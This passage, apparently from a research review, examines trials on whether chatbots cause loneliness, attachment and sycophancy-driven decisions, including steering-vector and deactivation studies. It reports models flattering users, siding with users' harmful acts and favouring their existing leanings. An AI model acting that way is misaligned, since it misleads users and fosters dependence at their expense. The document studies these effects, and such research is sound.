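The engaging-voice group spent 42% more time with the chatbot than the text group did. The neutral-voice group showed two thirds of that increase, and the engaging personality added the rest, about 36 seconds a day. The amounts of time were also small. Participants were instructed to use the chatbot for 140 minutes over the four weeks, and the text group averaged less than that.

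The prompts changed how the chatbot talked. Its messages triggered the chatbot-side classifiers more often in the engaging voice than in the neutral one. Users' messages showed no matching increase, and Phang and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbot's personality changed how people behaved towards it.

In the controlled trial, the classifiers applied to the chatbot's messages flagged the text chatbot more often than either voice version. On the live platform, voice conversations were much more emotional than text ones. Phang and colleagues infer that the platform difference arises because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A researcher with only the platform data could easily have concluded that voice itself made conversations more emotional.

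The trial's scoring method calls for some caution about the text result. A conversation was flagged if even one message triggered a classifier, so longer conversations had more chances to be flagged. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of replies would flag about 5% of conversations with five replies and about 40% of those with fifty. Phang and colleagues include an analysis that adjusts for this bias.

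The three chatbots ranked differently on emotional language and time spent, which matters for anyone who builds benchmarks. Text used the most emotional language, followed by the engaging voice and then the neutral voice. People spent the most time with the engaging voice and the least with text. More emotional language therefore went with longer use when comparing the two voices, but not across all three chatbots. DarkBench's user-retention score depends on whether a reply tries to foster friendship, which assumes that this kind of language is a sign of retention.

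The effects on users are less clear because the published account changed. Phang and colleagues report in their summary of the trial that, with time spent held constant, people in both voice groups had less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people in the text group. But heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The engaging voice thus appeared to take up the most time while leaving people less dependent than text did.

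The revised version of the trial paper no longer makes that claim. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. They still found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of it they were assigned.

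The first version may have overstated the certainty of some of its results. One of its regression tables lists 981 observations, but the table's 4,896 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of rows of data minus the number of quantities estimated) imply about 4,905 rows, or five per participant. Five rows from one person carry less information than one row from each of five people. If the regression treated them all as independent, its standard errors would be too small. In the worst case, where a person's five rows carry no more information than one, they would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and a result reported with a p-value of 0.01 should have had one of about 0.25. The first version also included a mixed model, a type of regression that can allow for repeated answers from the same person, which showed no significant effect of text or voice.

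The number of comparisons may have mattered too. With text and open-ended conversation as the baselines, there were two contrasts for chatbot version and two for task. Testing each on four outcomes makes 16 comparisons, not counting tests of whether the effects depend on time spent. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 16.

### The problem of adjusting for time spent

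Even with flawless statistics, the first version's result would have been hard to interpret because it held time with the chatbot constant. One group talked for longer than another, and how long participants talked depended partly on which version of the chatbot they had been given and partly on what sort of people they were. Comparing people with equal minutes, which may seem fairer, therefore means comparing different sorts of people.

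Suppose half of users are prone to attachment. They score 2 on the dependence scale and everyone else scores 1, whichever chatbot they use. Prone users talk two minutes a day longer than the others, and the engaging voice adds two minutes a day to everyone's use.

| | Minutes with text | Minutes with engaging voice | Dependence score with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not prone to attachment | 4 | 6 | 1 |
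| Prone to attachment | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Group average | 5 | 7 | 1.5 |

In this example, the voice has no effect on dependence, and both groups average 1.5. But among people who talk for six minutes a day, the text users are all prone to attachment and score 2, while the voice users are all from the half that is not and score 1. Comparing users at equal minutes therefore makes the voice seem to lower dependence by a full point.

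A regression makes the same mistake. If *voice* is 1 for the engaging voice and 0 for text, the equation that fits these numbers exactly is:

dependence = −1 + 0.5 × minutes − 1 × *voice*

Only proneness to attachment affects dependence here, so an extra minute doesn't add half a point of dependence and the voice doesn't protect people, though someone might read the coefficients that way. The real difference between the groups is the voice coefficient plus the minutes coefficient times the extra minutes the voice adds: −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

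The example reproduces all three results from the two versions of the trial paper: voice looks better at equal use, heavier users look worse, and the assigned groups do not differ. It shows that these results could appear together even if neither voice nor time spent affected anyone. It doesn't prove that this happened in the trial, where the numbers were far less tidy.

Adjusting for time can also hide a real harm. If all users were alike, the engaging voice kept them talking for two more minutes a day, and each extra minute caused a 0.1-point rise in dependence, the voice would raise dependence by 0.2 points. Comparing people who talked for the same number of minutes would show no difference, because the voice did harm only by making conversations longer. Research on engagement-seeking should mainly test for this kind of harm.

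Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for anything that happened after the assignment, avoids both problems. Adjusting for age, gender or loneliness before the trial is harmless and usually makes the estimate more precise. To learn how time spent with the chatbot affects people, researchers would have to assign that time as well, for instance by capping some people at five minutes a day and asking others to talk for half an hour.

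The results for conversation topics had the same weakness. Phang and colleagues report that, with time held constant, people assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent and with less problematic use. These differences lost significance at longer durations, and in the revised version they found no significant effect of topic either. Both users and the chatbot used more emotional language when the topics were personal, so here too the conversations changed without a detectable change in the outcomes.

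### Did heavy use make people worse off?

Most participants used the chatbot about as much as the instructions required, and a small number used it far more. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users had become less sociable, more dependent and more prone to problematic use over the study. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition in the top tenth. Among people who could choose their own topics, heavier users devoted more of their conversations to small talk.

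News coverage concentrated on this pattern. Fortune's article opened with the possible link between frequent, sustained use and loneliness. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link is only an association.

The correlation between time spent using the chatbot and change in socialization was −0.217, so differences in time account for less than 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed (0.217² ≈ 0.047). In the trial paper's regressions, Fang and colleagues expressed time in standard deviations and outcomes in scale points. A hypothetical coefficient of 0.1 for emotional dependence would mean that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average scored a tenth of a point higher on the scale from 1 to 5. The score averages nine answers, so this is about the same as answering one of the nine questions one step higher.

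A small average could still come from a few people who got much worse. It could also reflect who the heavy users were. People who socialized less before the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which suggests that some of the difference existed before the trial. But Fang and colleagues' regressions linked longer use to lower socialization even after adjusting for where people started. That makes starting levels a less likely explanation, but the adjustment can't rule out something that happened during the month, such as an illness that kept a participant away from friends and left more time for the chatbot.

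People who began with poor social lives used the chatbot more, and people who used it more tended to lose social contact. Yet those who began with poor social lives tended to gain social contact. Phang and colleagues point to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably report more company a month later. All four outcomes showed this pattern, so a lonely participant's improvement after four weeks is poor evidence that the chatbot helped.

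Comparing randomized groups deals with this problem, since extreme scores drift back toward the average in every group. Phang and colleagues report that among people who started with high dependence or problematic use, the engaging voice reduced both more than text did. This is intriguing because one might fear a warm, engaging chatbot most for such people. However, the starting levels were measured at the end of week one, when the chatbots could already have affected them.

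Longer studies can help show whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt. The choice of questionnaire therefore affects which direction researchers find, and the OpenAI–MIT trial gave researchers only four weeks to observe either pattern.

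### What the trial could not detect

By the end of the trial, participants on average were less lonely and also socialized less. The trial can't show whether the chatbot caused these changes, because every group had one. Loneliness might have fallen over those weeks anyway, or people might have answered differently once they were familiar with the questions. Phang and colleagues list adding a group without a chatbot among the changes they would make. A later experiment, in which people gave up chatbots for two weeks, partly addresses this limitation.

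Dropout is another concern, because only 39% of the people recruited completed the study. The smallest of the nine groups had 99 people at the end, close to the average of 109, so no version of the chatbot seems to have driven out vastly more people than the others. But different sorts of people could still have left each group. If reserved participants left because the engaging voice annoyed them, and talkative ones left because the text version bored them, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, even though random assignment had made them alike at the start.

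The researchers first measured dependence after participants had begun using the chatbot, which could also have concealed an effect. Suppose the engaging voice raised people's dependence from 1.5 to 1.9 in the first few days and kept it there, while text users remained at 1.5. Neither group's score would change between week one and week four. The final scores would still differ by 0.4, but a regression that adjusted for the week-one scores would remove most or all of that difference. The researchers could hardly have asked people how dependent they were on a chatbot they had not yet used, though many participants had used ChatGPT before. Comparing the final scores of the randomized groups, without adjusting for week one, would avoid the problem.

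Phang and colleagues add their own cautions. They expect most affective use to be voluntary, so assigning people topics that didn't interest them and a voice they didn't choose probably dampened it. Four weeks may be too short for emotional well-being to change, and people may not report their feelings accurately. The accounts also had memory and custom instructions switched on, so users could customize the chatbot, which the researchers neither required nor prevented.

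The trial's size also limited what it could detect. With about 327 people per version of the chatbot, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for scores from before the trial would lower that figure somewhat. The trial would probably have detected a large effect on the typical participant, but judging by the platform data, any harm may fall on a small group. If the engaging voice raised dependence by a full point in 3% of its users and had no effect on the rest, about ten people in the trial would have been badly affected. The average for everyone given that voice would have risen by only 0.03 points, which the trial would almost certainly have missed. Phang and colleagues therefore urge researchers to study the heaviest users directly, which would take either a much larger trial or one that recruits such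 people from the start.

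## Do later trials show that chatbots cause loneliness or attachment?

The OpenAI–MIT trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Later trials made that comparison possible by asking people either to start confiding in a chatbot or to give theirs up. Another trial gave everyone a chatbot but varied its friendliness far more precisely than a system prompt allows. It comes closest to connecting a lab score with what happens to users.

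### Setting the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied relationship-seeking, meaning how much a chatbot acts like a friend. In spring 2025 they had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. This sample matched the census on age, gender and race. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

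The researchers set the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers to produce the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, and adding it to the model's own at a chosen layer makes the replies more or less friendly without changing the model's instructions.

To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friend-like reply with a reserved reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friend-like replies likelier and subtracting it made the reserved ones likelier. If *h* stands for the model's own numbers and *v* for the vector, the steered model continues with

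*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At a dose of 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it gets a full copy of the vector, and at −1 it loses one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each dose in the four-week trial. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, whose developer, Meta, lets anyone download it.

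A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a chatbot to abandon its prompt by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a separate check with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with steering strength, and the replies stayed about as coherent as before.

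The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. People who got a friendlier chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two affected them.

Kirk and colleagues also randomized the topic (personal matters or debates about UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. They fixed session length, which avoids the main difficulty with the OpenAI–MIT results. About 90% of participants stayed to the end, far more than in the earlier trial.

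### Liking fades, but people are sadder to stop

The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking doses (0.5 and 1) and the two relationship-avoiding doses (−0.5 and −1). Every measure below runs from 0 to 100.

| Participants' ratings | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
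| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for advice or information | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The first row doesn't show how the gap in engagement shrank over time. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had come to find the friendly chatbots a little less engaging and the reserved ones more so. A developer who tests two personalities in a single session, as developers often do when collecting preferences for training, would overestimate how much people will enjoy the friendlier one a month later.

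Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose instead, by about 1.9 points a week across all doses and slightly faster at higher ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. The question was whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", so it may have meant something different on the final Friday than on the first. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the chatbot, especially by its relationship-seeking versions.

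The researchers also looked for signs of attachment without using a questionnaire. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye.

Some of the 44% who said goodbye were surely just being polite, since plenty of people thank their chatbots. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the month of use may not explain the whole difference. People who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9). But the 44% covers everyone in the trial, and the relationship-seeking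 and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ significantly on average. Goodbyes were most common at a moderately friendly dose but also fairly common at the coldest one, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the chatbot afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each person changed, and classed 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about stopping while liking the chatbot less. Compared with a reserved chatbot, rather than no chatbot, a relationship-seeking one added one such person for every 23 people exposed, or about 43 per 1,000. Judging by the reported odds ratio of 1.28, the share rose from roughly 21% to 25%. Discussing personal topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with discussing politics with a reserved one, added one such person for every 11 people, or about 91 per 1,000.

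"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 would qualify. The extra cases may also be largely due to the friendly versions losing their novelty. If liking tends to fall in one group and rise in the other, more people in the first group will show both falling liking and rising sadness, even if sadness rises equally in both groups.

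Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into one score for each. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are much more precise than those from the OpenAI–MIT trial. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

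People assigned to personal conversations ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than the single-session group, while the politics group did better than it. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that personal conversations more likely failed to provide a benefit than caused harm.

### From a lab score to an outcome

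For a lab benchmark in the same paper, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They took one reply per prompt and had GPT-4.1 score it from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Average scores rose by 0.95 points a year.

They then scored their own steered Llama on the same test at each dose, which lets them convert a benchmark score into a dose. If a commercial model scores as high as the steered Llama does at 0.3, its dose is 0.3. The median model released in 2025 had a dose of 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.39. Because the trial measured how people responded at each dose, a model's test score can be used to forecast its effect on users, which few benchmarks for this kind of behaviour allow.

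The forecast is that the effects peak at a moderate level. Attachment and people's intentions to seek AI companionship were both highest at 0.5 and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that talks effusively about its feelings and its childhood may put people off.

A benchmark that gives a worse mark for every extra bit of relationship-seeking would then put some models in the wrong order. Suppose that attachment, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows the curve 50 + 8λ − 8λ², which peaks at 0.5. (The curve and the four models below are invented.)

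| Model | Dose | Benchmark's order, worst first | Attachment | Actual order, most attachment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 4th | 50.7 | 3rd |
| Q | 0.3 | 3rd | 51.7 | 2nd |
| R | 0.5 | 2nd | 52.0 | 1st |
| S | 1.0 | 1st | 50.0 | 4th |

The benchmark measures every model's behaviour perfectly, yet the rank correlation between its ranking of the models and the actual ranking is −0.2. A developer who lowered S from 1.0 to 0.5 would get a better score and more attached users.

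Without S, the correlation is 1. A benchmark could pass a check of its predictive validity on models below the peak, then fail once models had moved past it. On another set of prompts, one unit of dose corresponded to 2.39 points of relationship-seeking, so a rise of 0.95 points a year is very roughly 0.4 units of dose. If the trend continued, the median new model would have passed 0.5 in 2026.

Ranking models by a single relationship-seeking score may still work for some other outcomes. Participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious rose roughly linearly with the dose of relationship-seeking, and the sycophancy scores also kept rising. The same score could therefore rank models correctly for one outcome and wrongly for another.

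The biggest of the conversion's several assumptions is that a commercial model affects people in the same way as a steered Llama with the same score. Kirk and colleagues never randomly assigned anyone to the commercial models. Those models may be smarter or funnier, or may speak aloud, and two chatbots can both score 6 out of 10 for different reasons, one because it jokes and the other because it says it cares. The test also scores single replies, whereas participants had about twenty conversations. The location of the peak is also uncertain. The study tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the peak could be at 0.3 or at 0.7. If it is at 0.3, the typical 2025 model would already have been at the peak.

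Researchers could test these assumptions by randomly assigning people to four or five commercial models with known scores and checking whether attachment follows the curve.

### Confiding in a chatbot, or not

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial with a comparison group that carried on as usual. The researchers asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. At the end, those who had done so were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group, had more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that 12,365 people took part and that those in the chatbot group found their conversations pleasant.

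This is the most direct evidence so far that chatbot conversations can cause loneliness, and the dinners are harder to explain away than a mood rating. But a trial with around 6,000 people in each group can reliably detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations, so even a clear result may reflect a small effect. The chatbot group also had a daily task that the comparison group lacked, and going over one's troubles every day might lower mood with or without a chatbot. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination and leave people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

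A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia also gave its comparison group a daily task. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three routines for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The trial was published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*.

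Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports reductions of about 9% with a human partner and about 2% with either the chatbot or the journal. Sam did improve students' mood just after a chat, and its messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did. Li thinks texting a person may have helped more because students could give support as well as receive it, since they offered much less support to Sam.

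The human partners had some advantages that have little to do with texting. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before they began, and that a third of the students with a human partner swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student might also invite them to a party. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. These objections affect the comparison between the human partners and the chatbot, but not the one between the chatbot and the journal, which is the one that shows the chatbot's own effect.

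That comparison found no difference, and UBC News notes that the trial doesn't show chatbots making anyone lonelier. But with roughly 100 students per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a harm or benefit a quarter of that size. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left limited room for improvement.

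Other experiments have found that chatbots help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes studies that compared an AI companion with doing nothing, watching online videos and talking to a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and people who had such a conversation every day for a week kept reporting relief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being at the end than students without one.

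Much of the conflict may be due to when researchers question participants. People may well feel less lonely right after a pleasant chat than they did 15 minutes earlier. The UBC trial and the Kirk trial both found short-lived lifts in mood like this, but no gain after two weeks or a month. Timing doesn't explain the result of the six-week study, but its chatbot was built to support well-being and may work differently from one built to be a friend.

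### Two weeks without AI

Trials in which people start using a chatbot provide little evidence about people who have used one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants temporarily. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

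Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (p = 0.028). That would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. They did not spend significantly more time socializing on average, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Both groups spent about the same time working.

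This effect is small, a third of the size the researchers had planned their sample to detect, but surveying each person several times made the estimate more precise than a single before-and-after comparison. The effect was still present two weeks later, at 0.16 standard deviations, when people were free to use AI again, though only 442 of the original 625 participants were still answering. The other group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

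People who give up ChatGPT for a study know they have given it up. They can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and they may also make an effort to fill the time. Partly for this reason, Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group abstain for one day, so that both groups would feel they had taken part in the same experiment. This did little to hide the difference between the groups, since the bonus was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. A better reason to trust the result is that emotional state and general well-being didn't improve. If participants had merely been telling the researchers that life was better without AI, they would probably have said so on those questions too.

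More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the fourteen-day group (14%) by the end of the two weeks. If the people who left the one-day group were busy and sociable, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group. The researchers got similar estimates after giving extra weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, but this can correct only for characteristics they measured.

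Even taken at face value, the result is weak evidence about flattery or engagement-seeking. When asked what they used ChatGPT for most often, 84.4% of participants said productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations they shared, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces the small exchanges that come with asking other people for help. Without AI, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, and 7.7% of participants' written comments mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

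A chatbot could cause that kind of loneliness even if it scored perfectly on every benchmark described so far. Someone who asks it how long to boil an egg, instead of phoning their mother, misses that conversation even if the chatbot replies only "seven minutes." Short, direct answers might even displace more human contact than chatty ones, if they make the chatbot more convenient to consult.

Daily time with AI made no difference to the effect of stopping, though one might expect the heaviest users to gain most if engagement-seeking were to blame. People who had held an account for longer saw larger drops in loneliness. These results are only suggestive, because participants estimated their own hours and long-standing users differ from newcomers in other ways. The study also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

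### People who choose a companion

Those people are easier to find on companion apps. A Stanford team surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Of the 1,131 users who answered, 244 also donated their chat histories, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

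A survey question about users' main reason for using the app would, on its own, have missed most of the emotional use found in the donated chats. Just under 12% of users named companionship as their main reason, but about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated conversations revolved around emotional and social support.

Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, those who used chatbots intensely tended to have lower well-being, especially if companionship was their main motive. People who disclosed more sensitive matters to their chatbots also tended to be worse off, although confiding in other people is usually associated with feeling better. People who took pride in their use or found it meaningful had high well-being scores. A one-time survey can't establish that loneliness worsened, as the headline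 suggests.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also followed Character.AI users over time, surveying 1,182 and reaching 439 of them again after about a year. How much people used chatbots at the first survey did not directly predict their well-being at the second. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

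Zhang and colleagues read this as displacement, with the chatbot taking time that would have gone to people. The data fit that account, but the associations between chatbot use, human contact and well-being all come from the same survey, so something else, such as losing a job, could explain them. The estimated effects through human contact are also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use. Still, the French trial and the deactivation experiment, which did randomize people, both found changes in in-person contact, which makes displacement more believable than it would be from the survey alone.

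### Is it attachment?

Kirk and colleagues call their measures of sadness, reliance, disclosure and feeling understood "attachment". Some psychologists object to that usage. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't demonstrate attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

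In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to that figure for comfort when distressed, uses the relationship as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation directly and comfort-seeking partly, through a question about wanting to discuss problems between sessions. They did not measure whether the chatbot gave anyone the confidence to explore other things.

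The review relies on a reconstructed set of studies, because the records of its original database search were lost, and it doesn't present that set as complete. It also covers studies only up to 2025. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* takes nearly the opposite view, that AI companions may be unusually potent objects of attachment, and cites experiments in which they relieved loneliness as effectively as a human stranger did.

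Addiction is even harder to establish. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Many researchers instead adapt criteria used for gaming or social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the resulting questionnaires may mix up emotional and practical dependence. An accountant who depends on a chatbot for tax work could get a similar score to a widower who depends on one for company.

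This distinction matters for validating a benchmark. A flattery score might predict the widower's kind of dependence but be unrelated to the accountant's. If the questionnaire combines the two, the score will look like a weak predictor even if it predicts the first kind well.

The Kirk trial could not have settled whether chatbots are addictive. Impram and colleagues look for three signs of addiction: loss of control, use that crowds out the rest of life, and continued use despite harm. Participants who talk for five to ten minutes a day on a researcher's schedule have little opportunity to show any of these. A trial of addiction would have to randomize the chatbot's behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did, but let people talk for as long as they liked.

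## Does flattery change what people decide, and do they want more of it?

Loneliness and attachment build up over weeks, but flattery could cause harm in a single conversation, for example if it leads someone who makes candles to quit their job the next morning. Researchers can look for such effects in short experiments, where they write the chatbot's instructions and vary how much it flatters. These are not field studies, and the researchers don't find out what participants do afterwards.

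Two of these experiments seem to disagree. In one, flattery made people surer that they were right. In the other, a chatbot that favoured people's first inclinations still drew them away from those inclinations.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse their users' actions. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. An LLM judge marked whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. On average, the models sided with 51% of the Reddit writers. They approved of 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a position.

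Human advisers approved of the user's action in 39% of the requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues write that the models approved 48% more often, which could mean 58% of the time (39 × 1.48) or 87% (39 + 48). Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), argues that the 48% means percentage points, because the most approving model, a version of Llama, approved 94% of the time, 55 points above the human rate.

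The 87% figure leaves out replies that took no position. The median model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so it explicitly approved of the user's action in roughly a quarter of all its replies.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved of the writer's conduct or sided with the Reddit readers who had faulted it. In one of these two, the researchers also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like), and in the other they varied its supposed author (a person or an AI). In the third experiment, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to approve or to disapprove.

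The table gives the estimated effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, author varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
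| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first reported two of these experiments in a preprint with the same title. The *Science* version adds the experiment that varied the supposed author and corrects for the number of outcomes tested. The effect sizes in the two earlier experiments did not change.

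The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew far more about those quarrels than a vignette could tell them. Approving replies still made them feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

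A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot influenced people by taking their side, which is relevant to the dispute over whether benchmarks should penalize warmth. People who knew that an AI had written the reply trusted the advice less, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition and no group without advice. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the quarrels discussed in the live chats, so the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded some participants to make apologies they didn't owe. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so the disapproving chatbot was the unusual one.

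### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann did include a comparison without a chatbot. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. In one, participants had $3 and could send any of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. Other tasks involved investing, voting, forecasting a company's earnings and working out a tax bill.

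Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away or after talking to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The chatbot had a baseline version and a more sycophantic one. The two versions differed by one instruction, which told the sycophantic chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Everyone did several tasks in each condition.

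The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up and had an LLM judge mark which ones the chatbot raised. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points.

The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average final choice of people who leaned towards a higher number and that of people who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

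| Compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Change among those leaning up | Change among those leaning down | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
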